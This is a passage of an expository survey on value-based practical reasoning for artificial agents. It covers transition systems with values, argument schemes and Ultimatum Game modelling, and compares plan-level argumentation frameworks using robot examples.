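*Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?* argues that Walton's model is misguided from the start. A decision concerns a proposal, not a proposition, so there are normally several good reasons on both sides, and the idea of a shifting burden of proof is misleading. The extended scheme avoids part of this problem. A challenge about a side effect or an alternative produces a second argument with its own value and leaves the first reason intact, and the ordering of values supplies the subjective element that the paper argues is needed. But if two actions exclude each other, the framework still rejects the argument for the losing one, so someone who sees only the accepted arguments will not learn that there was a good reason on the other side.

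### A map of states and actions

A program needs something to check these questions against. In 2005 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek published a structure for modelling several agents that act at the same time. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, added values to it. The result is a transition system with values, or AATS+V, with these components:

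- **Q**, a finite set of states, one of which, **q₀**, is the initial state
- **Ag**, a finite set of agents
- **Acᵢ**, the set of actions available to each agent i, where no two agents share an action
- **ρ**, a function that gives, for each action, the states in which the agent can perform it
- **τ**, a function that takes a state and a joint action and returns the next state
- **Φ**, a set of basic propositions, such as "the gate is open"
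- **π**, a function that gives the propositions that are true in each state
- **V**, a set of values
- **δ**, a function that takes two states and a value and returns + if moving from the first state to the second promotes the value, − if it demotes it, and = if it does neither

A joint action contains one action for every agent, and doing nothing counts as an action. "Joint" means that the agents act at the same moment, whether or not they cooperate. Since τ depends on the whole joint action, an agent often can't predict the next state from its own action alone.

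The function δ labels steps between states rather than the states themselves, because the same state can be an improvement or a setback depending on the starting state. For example, ending up with $100 promotes wealth only for someone who started with less.

The scheme now has an exact form. In state q₀, agent i should perform action α as its part of joint action j if three conditions hold:

1. τ(q₀, j) = q₁, so the joint action leads to state q₁.
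2. Some proposition p is true in one of the states q₀ and q₁ and false in the other.
3. δ(q₀, q₁, v) = + for some value v.

A program can find every argument of this form by listing the joint actions possible in the current state and looking up the state each one leads to and the sign δ gives that transition for each value. A plus sign yields an argument for the agent's part in the joint action, and a minus sign yields an argument against it. The program can answer most critical questions by lookup too. To find a harmful side effect, it checks whether the same transition has a minus sign for another value w, written δ(q₀, q₁, w) = −. To find another way of promoting v, it searches for a different joint action that leads to a state q₂ with δ(q₀, q₂, v) = +. The program then puts the arguments into a value-based argumentation framework, where the agent's ordering of values determines which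 attacks succeed.

### Three stages

Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide the reasoning into three stages. In **problem formulation**, the agent or its designer decides which facts, actions and values are relevant and builds the transition system. Eight of the seventeen questions belong to this stage because their answers are part of that system. They include whether an action has the stated consequences and whether a goal promotes a value. In **epistemic reasoning**, the agent answers two questions: which state it is in and whether the other agents will do their part. The remaining seven questions, on side effects and alternatives, belong to **action selection**, when the agent generates its arguments and evaluates them by its ordering of values.

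The order of the stages matters when several agents deliberate together. If they agree on the model and on the current state, they will generate the same arguments, so any remaining disagreement must come from how they rank their values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare these stages with those of a legal case, in which the court first decides what evidence is relevant, then resolves conflicts in it, and finally rules on points of law.

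### The farmer and the river

Atkinson and Bench-Capon demonstrate the method on an old puzzle that they first worked through in a 2007 journal article. A farmer coming home from market with a chicken, a bag of seeds and a dog must cross a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of the three. Unless the farmer is there, the chicken will eat the seeds and the dog will eat the chicken.

A state records what is on each bank. There are six joint actions: everyone does nothing, the farmer rows alone, the farmer rows with the seeds, the dog or the chicken, or they all continue home. The animals eat whenever they can. The farmer has these values, in descending order of importance:

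1. Keeping the chicken and keeping the seeds, which rank equally.
2. Progress, which moving a possession to the far bank promotes and returning to an earlier state demotes.
3. Not carrying a possession back to the near bank, which counts as a lesser loss of progress.
4. Friendship, which travelling with the dog promotes.

At the start, the scheme produces an argument for rowing the dog across, because this promotes progress and friendship. The critical question about side effects leads to the objection that the chicken would eat the seeds. The farmer ranks the seeds above progress and friendship, so the objection succeeds. The argument for taking the seeds fails in the same way, because the dog would eat the chicken. Rowing alone also loses a possession, and waiting repeats the current state, so only the argument for taking the chicken survives.

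The farmer then applies the same procedure on each bank:

| Crossing | Choice | Why it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the chicken over | It promotes progress and loses nothing |
| 2 | Row back alone | Waiting or taking the chicken back would repeat a state |
| 3 | Take the dog over | It promotes progress and friendship, while taking the seeds would promote only progress |
| 4 | Bring the chicken back | It is only a lesser loss of progress, while leaving the chicken with the dog would lose it, and the other options repeat a state |
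| 5 | Take the seeds over | It promotes progress, and every other option demotes a value |
| 6 | Row back alone | It demotes nothing |
| 7 | Take the chicken over | It promotes progress, and everything is now across |

The puzzle has two solutions, which differ in whether the farmer takes the dog or the seeds on the third crossing. Ordinary search treats them as equally good, but this farmer has a reason to choose the dog.

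The farmer solves the puzzle by choosing the best step each time, without looking ahead, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon emphasise, but much of the foresight is in the definition of progress. They treat carrying an item back as less bad than repeating a state, on the grounds that a backward step might lie on the path to a solution. If both counted as equal losses, friendship would break the tie at the fourth crossing, and the farmer would take the dog back and return to the state they had just left. Whether a step repeats a state also depends on the route so far, but δ compares only two states, so the modeller has to know the route when labelling the steps.

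### Goals that depend on where the agent starts

The 2007 version handles goals poorly. A goal is a set of basic propositions with fixed truth values, so an agent can achieve it in only one way, and nobody can dispute whether it has done so. The 2007 version also leaves the plus and minus signs unexplained. Atkinson and Bench-Capon revised this part in *States, goals and values* (2016) by adding two small logic programs. One defines goals in terms of basic propositions. For example, it defines a crash as two trains being in their shared tunnel at once. The other replaces δ with rules that link goals to values by checking whether a goal condition holds before and after a step.

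This gives four types of goal:

| Type | Condition before the step | Condition after the step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | False | True | Getting to New Orleans |
| Remedy | True | False | Getting rid of a thirst |
| Maintenance | True | True | Staying successful |
| Avoidance | False | False | Not having a train crash |

An agent that has values can work out which goals are worth having in its present state. If the designer gave it a fixed list of goals instead, the list would need constant editing. For example, someone may want to visit New Orleans without wanting to live there, so the designer would have to delete that goal after the visit and restore it when the wish returned.

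The rules also show disagreements that an ordering of values would hide. Mary and Jane are each offered a better-paid job in Australia that would make them famous, but their partners would stay in Britain. Both value money, relationships and happiness. In Jane's rules, success promotes happiness, while in Mary's, living apart from a partner demotes it. Jane moves, and Mary stays if she ranks happiness above money. They could rank these values identically and still choose differently, because they disagree about what makes them happy. Since the rules are explicit, Mary can ask Jane whether she will really be happy in a long-distance relationship.

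If each persuades the other, both will believe that moving promotes happiness in one way and demotes it in another. An ordering of values can't settle the choice, so they need priorities among the rules. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losses than about equal gains, as one source of such priorities. A loss-averse agent puts maintenance and avoidance goals ahead of achievement and remedy goals, and so would stay.

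Thresholds can also weaken the influence of an ordering. Some employees always want more money, while others stop caring about it once they have enough. Suppose every employee already has enough money and enough free time. A pay rise will attract only the first group to overtime, and only if they keep enough free time. A pay cut may lead the second group to work overtime too, by pushing them below their threshold. This follows from the rules, not from observing real employees, but it shows that one cannot predict an agent's choice from its ordering alone.

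### Actions valued for themselves

People also do things because they like doing them. *Taking the Long View*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, gives the example of Tom, who enjoys fishing, and Dick, who does not. They end up with fish whether Tom fishes while Dick rests or the other way round, so the states before and after are the same in both cases. The original δ therefore has to give both steps the same label, although only one promotes pleasure. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a second function, **ε**, which labels the joint action itself with +, − or = for each value.

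*Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) had already proposed a more thorough change. It adapts a theory of commands by the philosopher Charles Hamblin, in which actions and states have equal status because one can order somebody either to do something or to bring something about. Each step in the model leads from a state at a particular time to an event, which has a duration and consists of what all the agents do, and then from the event to the next state. An action that is worthwhile in itself promotes its value in the first half of the step, while a worthwhile result promotes its value in the second. The scheme gets a shorter variant without new circumstances or a goal: in circumstances R, the agent should do A, because doing A promotes V.

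Their example is a man waiting on a station platform with a novel he is looking forward to reading and a student's thesis he is not looking forward to. He could also go to the buffet, but it is on a distant platform and he might miss his train. Reading the novel promotes enjoyment, reading the thesis promotes duty, going to the buffet promotes refreshment, and catching the train promotes punctuality. If he expects the train soon, he goes to the buffet only if he ranks refreshment above punctuality. If he does not, he reads the novel or the thesis, depending on whether he ranks enjoyment or duty higher.

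An ordinary transition system could represent this only with extra states such as "has read chapter one of the novel". The number of states would grow quickly, and the model would still misdescribe the man's reason, because he enjoys reading, not having read a chapter. Bench-Capon and Atkinson add that his preferences may change as he waits. Once he has had a drink, refreshment matters less, and after he has read for a while, duty may matter more. The orderings in a value-based framework are fixed, so the agent would need a new one as time passes.

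### Twelve reasons for and against

Atkinson and Bench-Capon combine these additions in a list of reasons for and against taking part in a joint action. Each reason concerns either a condition the agent wants to be true or the action itself. An N marks a reason against. The examples use the park gate again.

| Reason | Effect of the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Maintains the condition | Keep the gate shut, so that the park stays quiet |
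| R2N | Removes it | Don't let the motorbikes in, because they would end the quiet |
| R3 | Achieves it | Let the paramedics in, so that the patient gets treatment |
| R4N | Leaves it unachieved | Don't turn them away, because the patient would stay untreated |
| R5 | Ensures it for the future | Fit bollards, so that the paths stay free of cars for good |
| R5N | Ensures its opposite | Don't sell the park for a motorway, because it would never be quiet again |
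| R6 | Prevents its opposite | Fit bollards, so that no car can ever hit a walker |
| R6N | Prevents it from ever holding | Don't fit bollards, because no ambulance could ever reach a patient |
| R7 | Makes it achievable at the next step | Unlock the gate, so that the ambulance can drive in when it arrives |
| R8N | Puts it at risk at the next step | Don't leave the gate unlocked, because a car could then drive in |
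| R9 | Is worthwhile in itself | Walk round the park, for the pleasure of walking |
| R9N | Is unwelcome in itself | Don't patrol in the rain, because it is miserable |

The 2007 scheme covered only R2N, R3 and, for some actions, R9. It left out reasons that matter when a chess player can force a draw at once, play a safe line that keeps the draw available, or unbalance the game. If the player looks only at the next state, the safe line just takes time (R9N). The player would choose it because the opponent may make a mistake that allows an easy win (R7). Unbalancing the game is exciting (R9) and may lead to a win, but it risks a loss (R8N) and gives up the certain draw (R6N).

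The reasons differ in strength. R8N may be the weakest, since the agent might still avert the loss at the next step, whereas under R5N the loss is inevitable. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest ranking arguments that rest on the same value by their type of reason, but leave the details to future work. The ranking would help with the dilemma at the gate when both arguments rest on safety.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also describe a way to stop an agent's preferences from overriding some considerations. If a moral objection is just another argument with a value, an agent that ranks money above morality can ignore it. A designer can instead make the objection an undercutter, which attacks the step from "this promotes a value" to "so there is a reason to do it". No ranking of values can override an undercutter, so the agent has to refute it or give up the argument. They doubt whether this approach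 is always desirable, or even whether it ever is.

### How much the model builder has already decided

Whoever builds the model chooses the states, the available actions, their effects and the plus and minus signs before the agent compares its values. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim (2016), in *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams*, acknowledge this as a limitation of the 2007 version. They list seven kinds of knowledge that practical reasoning requires and say that three are hard-coded in the diagram: what actions cause, what the agent can do, and which values each step affects. Any argument about these has to take place before the agent starts to reason, so most of the remaining disagreement is about how the values are ordered.

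The limitation is worse for an agent on its own. In the example given with the three stages, one agent can challenge another's formulation of the problem only because it has a different diagram. An agent that checks its plans against its own diagram will find that every action has exactly the consequences it expects, so it can never raise an objection under eight of the seventeen questions. If the designer of a gatekeeper left out medical emergencies, no query will return an argument for opening the gate to an ambulance, and the agent will fail as the bollards did.

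Atkinson and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2006 about belief-desire-intention agents, whose designers fix the available plans and the method of choosing between them in advance. The logic programs in the later papers partly address this complaint. They contain the reasons an action has an effect and that effect promotes a value, so a critic can dispute a particular rule, as Mary does with Jane. A critic has much less to dispute when the worth of each outcome is a single number. But someone also has to write the rules, and an agent cannot question a rule or add a missing state without another source of information, such as a second agent with a different model or a person who notices the omission.

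## Choosing when the outcome depends on others

The farmer at the river could foresee the result of every crossing, because the animals always eat when they can. An agent that deals with people or other agents can seldom predict results so reliably. The argument scheme gives it a reason to do its part in a joint action, but it controls only that part, and whether the action promotes the intended value may depend on what the others do.

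The Ultimatum Game, which economists have studied since 1982, is a simple case of this. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers a share of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer has 100 units and argues for offering 20, on the grounds that keeping 80 promotes wealth. This is an argument for a joint action that the proposer can't bring about alone, because the responder must accept the 20.

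Under the 2007 method, the proposer can answer this objection by arguing either that a refusal would do no serious harm or that the responder will not refuse. The first answer depends only on the proposer's own values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2017) point out in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* that the second needs a separate argument from the responder's side, based on the responder's beliefs, model of the situation, ordering of values and assumptions about the proposer. The proposer usually knows little about any of these.

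Guessing what the other player will do doesn't work well either. If people cared only about their own money, as classical economics assumes, the responder would accept any offer above zero, but real responders often refuse low offers. Agents that assume others are like themselves also tend to do badly. Atkinson and Bench-Capon make the same criticism of their own 2012 model of the game, which used people's values to explain their offers but relied on assumptions about the other player that they could not justify.

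### Arguing from every possible response

In *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon proposed that the agent consider how its values are affected by all the joint actions that contain its own action, instead of picking out one joint action. The agent needs only its own transition system to do this.

They apply the idea to the Ultimatum Game with six values. Two are the money of each player. Generosity requires giving away a reasonable amount, and equality requires that both players receive the same. The last two are the contentment of each player. The responder is content with a good offer and discontented with a low one. The proposer is content when the responder accepts a low offer, and discontented when the responder refuses one, since a higher offer might have succeeded. In the later version of the model, the offers have these effects:

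| Offer | If the responder accepts | If the responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 50%) | Promotes both players' money, generosity and the responder's contentment; demotes equality | Promotes generosity; demotes the proposer's money and contentment |
| Equal (50%) | Promotes both players' money, generosity and the responder's contentment | Promotes generosity; demotes the proposer's money and contentment |
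| Fair (35% to 50%) | Promotes both players' money; demotes equality | Demotes the proposer's money |
| Low (under 35%) | Promotes both players' money and the proposer's contentment; demotes equality and the responder's contentment | Demotes the proposer's money and contentment |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon enter equality only as something that unequal splits demote, although by their own definition an equal split should promote it.

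An equal offer promotes generosity whatever the responder does, so predicting a refusal doesn't weaken the argument for it. A very high offer cannot promote the proposer's contentment, which is an equally secure argument against it. Other arguments are weaker because they depend on the responder. For example, a low offer *can* promote the proposer's money and *can* demote the proposer's contentment. A proposer who knows something about how people respond may be able to replace "can" with "probably will".

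This is enough to steer a proposer who ranks generosity first towards an equal or very high offer, but it doesn't help one who ranks money first. Every offer promotes the proposer's money if the responder accepts it and demotes it if the responder rejects it.

Extra agents complicate the method less than one might expect. If n agents have m actions each, there are mⁿ joint actions, but the agent only has to distinguish the outcomes its own action could lead to. Suppose five responders vote on a fair offer, and each independently has a one-in-six chance of voting against it. The proposer doesn't need to know who votes which way, only that the offer has about a 96% chance of passing if a majority is enough and about a 40% chance if the vote has to be unanimous.

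### Weights and probabilities

To choose between offers that all put money at risk, the proposer needs to know how much each value matters and how likely each response is. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore have the agent give each value a weight. Each joint action promotes or demotes each value to some extent, which is a positive or negative number, and the utility of the joint action is the sum of these extents multiplied by the weights. If p is the probability that the others respond as the agent hopes, then the expected utility of the agent's own action is:

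p × (utility of the joint action it hopes for) + (1 − p) × (utility of the worst joint action)

This is exact when there are only two possible responses. It is a lower bound when there are more, because the agent assumes it will get the worst response if it doesn't get the one it wants.

Using weights is a considerable departure from the earlier method. In *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon studied a similar game in which the second player has no say, and emphasised that their approach did not require anyone to estimate utilities or weights.

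This calculation can favour a generous offer even when the proposer is selfish. Suppose a proposer with 100 units to divide cares only about money, and responders accept an offer of 20 half the time and an offer of 45 in 95% of cases. Offering 20 earns the proposer 0.5 × 80 = 40 units on average, while offering 45 earns 0.95 × 55 = 52.25. Offering 20 would be better only if responders accepted it more than about 65% of the time.

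The example also shows a problem with how Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare offers. They call an action dominant if its expected utility is at least as high as that of every alternative for all values of p, and they use the same p for each action. By this test, a low offer is dominant for a proposer who values only money, because keeping 80 is better than keeping 55 at any single rate of acceptance. But responders see the offer before they answer, so the rate of acceptance depends on the offer. The proposer should compare each offer at its own rate, and the "dominant" offer may then be worse.

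### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Using a single p is reasonable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, yet people in experiments do not always defect.

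Atkinson and Bench-Capon measure money from a baseline of 1, which a player can always secure by defecting. They also let players care about the other's money and add two further values. Guilt counts against defecting on a cooperator, and self-esteem counts against cooperating with a defector, because the cooperator may feel they should have known better. If guilt and lost self-esteem each cost one unit, the utilities are:

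| What the player values | Cooperating, if the other cooperates / defects | Defecting, if the other cooperates / defects | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | 2 / −1 | 4 / 0 | Defect |
| Own money, and the other's at half weight | 3 / 1 | 3.5 / 0 | Cooperate if the other has less than a 67% chance of cooperating |
| Both of these and guilt | 3 / 1 | 2.5 / 0 | Cooperate |
| Both of these and self-esteem, without guilt | 3 / 0 | 3.5 / 0 | Defect |

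The recommended choice in the second row is to cooperate, even though the other player probably won't. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 unit, but the defector gains 4, which count as 2 at half weight and so outweigh the loss.

An adviser can use such figures to make three types of argument. The strongest is that an action is dominant. The next is that it is better within some range of probabilities, and the weakest is that its expected utility is never negative, so it at least does no harm. An opponent can object that a value is irrelevant or missing, that a weight is wrong, or that the probability lies outside the range.

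Because the objections involve numbers, the two sides can check whether an objection would change the choice. Suppose only money counts, and they disagree about how much weight to give the other player's money. Defecting is dominant for any weight up to a quarter, and cooperating is dominant for any weight from two thirds upwards. Disagreeing over 0.7 or 0.9 therefore makes no difference to the choice, but disagreeing over 0.2 or 0.5 might.

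A researcher can also get whichever answer they want by choosing which values to include. Adding guilt makes cooperation dominant, and adding self-esteem at the same weight makes defection dominant. If researchers may add values after seeing what a player did, no choice could count against the theory. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses values to explain what people do, but not much of one for a designer who fixes an agent's weights in advance, because the weights then specify what the agent should do.

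### How people play

Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders refused 16% of the offers. The sample is narrow in some ways, because 28 of the results come from the United States and 64% come from groups made up mainly of economics or business students.

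An average offer of 40% rules out the simple prediction that proposers offer as little as possible, but it doesn't show what they value. They may like fairness, or, like the selfish proposer who offers 45, they may want to keep as much as they can and expect responders to refuse low offers.

*In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, offers better evidence from games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, for stakes of a day or two's wages. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale-hunting Lamelara of Indonesia. Fear of refusal poorly explains many of these offers. Tsimané and Aché responders refused nothing, but their proposers still offered 37% and 51% on average. Among the groups for which Henrich and colleagues could estimate the offer that would have earned proposers the most, only the Hadza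 of Tanzania came close to it, and every other group offered more on average.

That last finding is better supported for some groups than for others. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) resampled the data in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*. The average offer among the Orma of Kenya exceeded the estimated best offer in nearly every sample, but the average among the Sangu farmers of Tanzania exceeded it in fewer than half.

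Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people gain from working together and by how much they rely on markets. Together, the two rankings explained 68% of the variation in average offers between societies. Age, sex and relative wealth did not help to predict what individuals offered.

### Do the values predict the offers?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon used this study to test their model. They assigned each of several societies a set of weights based on descriptions of its daily life, calculated the best offer for a proposer with those weights, and compared it with the offers people made.

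| Society | Values with the most weight | Best offer in the model | Most common offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara | Generosity | Equal | 50% |
| Orma | Responder's contentment | Equal | 50% |
| Machiguenga | Own money only | Low | 15% and 25% |
| Aché | Own money and generosity | Equal | 50% and 40% |
| Hadza | Both players' money | Equal if the chance of acceptance is under 40%, otherwise low | 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small one |
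| Gnau and Au (Papua New Guinea) | Proposer's contentment | Fair if the chance of acceptance is under 40%, otherwise low | 40% (Gnau), 30% (Au) |

The match supports the model less than it seems to. The modellers set the weights according to their own opinions, after the results were public, and Henrich and colleagues had already used the same descriptions of daily life to interpret the offers. With six weights to set and only four possible offers to match, many other profiles would fit equally well. Swapping the Lamelara and Orma profiles, for instance, would give the same two answers. The model's equal offer also matches only the most common Lamelara offer, and is below their average of 58%.

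The Hadza data come closest to testing the model, because it has to explain the offers in two camps with one set of weights. Responders in the large camp refused four of the five offers of 20% or less, and those in the small camp refused five of sixteen. The model therefore recommends an equal offer in the large camp and a low one in the small camp, and these were the most common offers. But the Hadza are also the group whose proposers came close to maximizing their earnings, so self-interest alone would explain their offers.

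The model fits the Gnau and the Au badly. Atkinson and Bench-Capon attribute the Au's lower offers to their lower refusal rate, 27% against 40% among the Gnau. But the model switches to a low offer when the acceptance rate reaches 40%, and the Gnau accepted 60% of offers, so it recommends a low offer for both groups. The Au's most common offer was lower than the Gnau's, but their average offer was higher, at 43% against 38%.

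So far, the model mostly redescribes the offers in terms of values. For future work, Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest a better test that would establish people's values with a questionnaire, derive their offers from the answers, and only then let them play.

### Values and norms in simulation

In *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019) made the comparison more systematic by testing value-based players against rival models. They simulated groups of 32 players and compared the players' behaviour with human data from five earlier studies.

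The value-based players care about both wealth and fairness, but each weighs them differently. A proposer demands the split it likes best, without considering that the responder might refuse. A responder accepts the split if it prefers it to refusing. Refusal counts as perfectly fair but brings almost no wealth.

Norm-based players do what they think others expect of them, so "norm" here means a perceived expectation, not an institution's rule. A responder refuses any demand above the average it has seen. A proposer demands an amount halfway between the highest demand responders have accepted and the lowest they have refused. A third type of player cares only about money and learns which choices pay.

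Mercuur and colleagues let each type play until its behaviour settled, and compared the result with how people play in their first round:

| Players | Average share the proposer demands | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 81% |
| Self-interested learners | 55% | 60% |
| Value-based | 56% | 82% |
| Norm-based | 49% | 50% |

The value-based players match people almost exactly, but a close match was likely. Mercuur and colleagues chose the two numbers that describe the players' values, an average and a spread, by searching about 80,000 combinations for the best fit to these same two results. In the best fit, players cared somewhat more about fairness than about wealth, which could be checked against other data on people's values. The self-interested learners' results are more informative, because no setting of their one adjustable number reproduced both the demands and the acceptances.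 However, this is evidence only against this particular learning model, and Mercuur and colleagues did not try other learning rates.

Over ten rounds, people's demands rose slightly and their acceptance rate dipped and then recovered, whereas value-based players did the same thing in every round. Norm-based proposers followed the human demands closely. Norm-based responders did not resemble people, because each took the first demand it saw as its limit, and about half of the next demands were higher. Groups that mixed the two types matched people best. With about ten norm-based players out of 32, most results fell within the human range, but acceptance still did not recover in the later rounds.

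In these mixed groups, each player acts either always on values or always on norms, so none has to weigh one against the other. The value-based proposers also do not learn from refusals. A proposer that reasoned as Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest could learn from refusals without changing its values, by lowering its estimate of p after each one and raising its offer when the calculation favoured a higher offer.

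## Comparing plans that serve several values

The agents described so far choose one action at a time. Most tasks take several actions, and each action may promote some values and demote others. An agent that always picks the best next action can end up carrying out a plan it would have rejected if it had evaluated the whole plan.

Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, give the example of a robot that has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy for its user. It has three values: privacy, safety, and keeping itself in good condition. Six actions, labelled α₁ to α₆, make up three possible routes:

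| Route | Actions | Effects on values |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | Cut through the neighbour's garden (α₁), then go on to the pharmacy (α₆) | Demotes privacy |
| Road | Take the ordinary path (α₂), then cross the road away from the crosswalk (α₃) | Promotes privacy, demotes safety |
| Crosswalk | Take the ordinary path (α₂), use the crosswalk (α₄), then step into water (α₅) | Promotes privacy and safety, demotes good condition |

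### Looking further than the next step

Suppose water would ruin the robot, so it ranks good condition first, safety second and privacy third. If it looks only one step ahead, it takes the ordinary path, because this promotes privacy and the garden demotes it. At the road it uses the crosswalk, because this promotes safety. The only way on is then through the water, which demotes good condition, its highest value, whereas the garden route would have demoted only privacy, its lowest.

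Some of the twelve reasons that Atkinson and Bench-Capon list concern later states. *Taking the Long View* defines them using temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. For a condition φ, Xφ means that φ is true in the next state, Fφ that it is true at some point in every possible future, and Gφ that it is true now and in every later state. A condition is contingent if it is neither always true nor always false from now on. An action that leads from state q₁ to state q₂ can then affect φ in four ways:

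- It **ensures** φ if φ is contingent in q₁ and always true from q₂ on.
- It **prevents** φ if φ is contingent in q₁ and always false from q₂ on.
- It **enables** φ if φ is false in both states but can become true one step later.
- It **risks** losing φ if φ is true in both states but can become false one step later.

Combining the operators gives weaker versions. For example, XFGφ means that from the next state on, every path eventually reaches a point after which φ stays true. An action can therefore ensure φ without achieving it immediately.

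Let φ be "the robot is dry". Using the crosswalk keeps the robot dry for now but leaves it one step from the water, so the robot has a reason against using it. This reason comes too late, because the robot is already at the road and its other option is to cross dangerously. To choose the garden, it would have to see from home that both ways of continuing from the ordinary path are bad. Atkinson and Bench-Capon allow for this by applying the definitions repeatedly, so that an action can also risk leading to another action that risks a loss.

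Each extra step greatly increases the work. Three agents with two actions each have up to eight joint actions in every state, so there are up to 32,768 sequences over five steps. The resulting arguments are also still about the next action.

### Arguments about whole plans

Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by making complete plans the subject of the arguments. Their method has two stages. The first uses modal logic, in this case a logic of what is true after an action. The formula Do(α)φ is true in a state if doing α there leads to a state in which φ is true. If s₀ is the robot's home and p means "the robot is at the pharmacy", this statement says that the garden route works:

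s₀ ⊨ Do(α₁)Do(α₆)p

A plan is any finite sequence of actions for which a statement like this holds. The model is simpler than a transition system with values because it has only one agent and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

The designer labels steps with the values they promote or demote. For each plan and each value v, a program then checks whether the plan reaches the goal with a step that promotes v, and whether it reaches the goal with a step that demotes v. Both can be true of the same plan. For the pharmacy, these checks produce the last column of the table above.

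In the second stage, each result becomes an argument. If plan λ promotes the value v, the result is an **ordinary argument** for following λ, written ⟨+v, λ⟩. If λ demotes v, the result is a **blocking argument** against following it, written ⟨−v, ¬λ⟩. Ordinary arguments for different plans attack each other, and so do ordinary and blocking arguments about the same plan. Blocking arguments never attack each other, since the agent can object to several plans at once. As in a value-based argumentation framework, the ordering of values determines which attacks succeed. If two values tie, the attacks succeed in both directions.

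Luo and colleagues rank safety first, good condition second and privacy third. The six arguments then work out as follows:

- **Garden:** The only argument about this route is the objection from privacy. Nothing attacks it, because the route promotes no value and so has no argument in its favour.
- **Road:** The objection from safety defeats the argument from privacy, so the robot rejects this route.
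- **Crosswalk:** The objection from good condition defeats the argument from privacy, but the argument from safety defeats that objection. Both arguments for the route are therefore acceptable.

The only preferred extension contains the two arguments for the crosswalk and the objections to the other routes, so the robot uses the crosswalk and gets wet.

Luo and colleagues prove that a preferred extension never supports two different plans, so the robot cannot accept parts of both. They also prove that any ordinary argument based on the highest value involved belongs to at least one preferred extension. They leave out audiences because they aim to plan for one agent, not to explain why several agents choose differently. A related paper, *Argumentation based Reasoning about Plans Maintenance Goals and Norms*, also turns properties of plans into arguments, but the properties are how well the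 best plans achieve goals and comply with norms.

### Where the highest value decides too much

The framework does badly with the robot that water would ruin. When good condition ranks first, the objection to getting wet defeats both arguments for the crosswalk. The safety objection still defeats the argument for the road, and there is still no argument for the garden. The robot therefore has no acceptable plan and the user gets no medicine, even though one route harms only the least important value.

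A designer could fix this by adding a value that reaching the pharmacy promotes, such as the user's health. The result then depends on where health ranks. If it ranks just above privacy, the robot takes the garden route. If it ranks first, each route has an argument that survives every objection, and the framework accepts all three.

A similar problem arises when two plans both promote the highest-ranked value. Under the original ordering, with safety first, a fourth route that uses the crosswalk and stays dry would be as good as the wet route for safety and privacy and better for the robot's condition. But the framework accepts either route, because both promote safety and their arguments from safety defeat each other. The objection to getting wet has no effect because the argument from safety defeats it.

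The framework also does not count how often a plan affects a value, so a route through ten gardens gets the same blocking argument as a route through one. Contrary to what Luo and colleagues say, their approach can select a plan that demotes the highest value if another step of the plan promotes that value. The arguments for and against the plan then defeat each other, and the argument for the plan can be in a preferred extension.

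In *Formal Argumentation and Modal Logic*, Chesñevar, Dix and colleagues (2025) present a revised version in which an argument can include a set of values. The agent can compare two sets by their highest values (the "democratic" way) or by their lowest (the "elitist" way). They observe that the 2022 framework is equivalent to the democratic way.

The democratic and elitist ways give different results for the crosswalk route under the original ordering. The arguments for the route are based on privacy and safety, and the objection is based on good condition. The democratic way accepts the route because safety ranks above good condition, while the elitist way rejects it because privacy ranks below good condition.

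Chesñevar and colleagues conclude that the elitist way leaves the robot without a plan. However, their version of the example omits an argument that their definitions provide for any plan that demotes no values. The first route qualifies because it affects no values in their version. With this argument included, one preferred extension accepts the first route, which seems a sensible choice for a cautious robot.

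Under the elitist way, an extra benefit can also count against a plan, which is a more serious problem. If the crosswalk route promoted safety alone, its lowest value would be safety, and the robot would accept it. The robot rejects the route only because it also promotes privacy.

### Choosing a meal by numbers

In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) let a belief-desire-intention agent use values to choose between plans while it is running, instead of following an order that its programmer fixed. In their example, someone who is trying to lose weight eats cake on their birthday, but it would still be better to walk to the shop for the cake than to drive. Both decisions affect health, so the agent should consider them together.

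Their test case is a care robot that serves a meal to an elderly user. Its options form a tree, in which each goal branches into alternative plans and each plan branches into the sub-goals it must complete in order. To serve a meal, the robot has to choose it, prepare it and have the user eat it. The designer attaches numbers to the plans for their effects on four values, one of which is following the user's desires. Over the whole tree, the effects add up to:

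| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza from a local shop | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

The figures for local pizza are averages, because the weather has an even chance of being good enough to walk to the shop.

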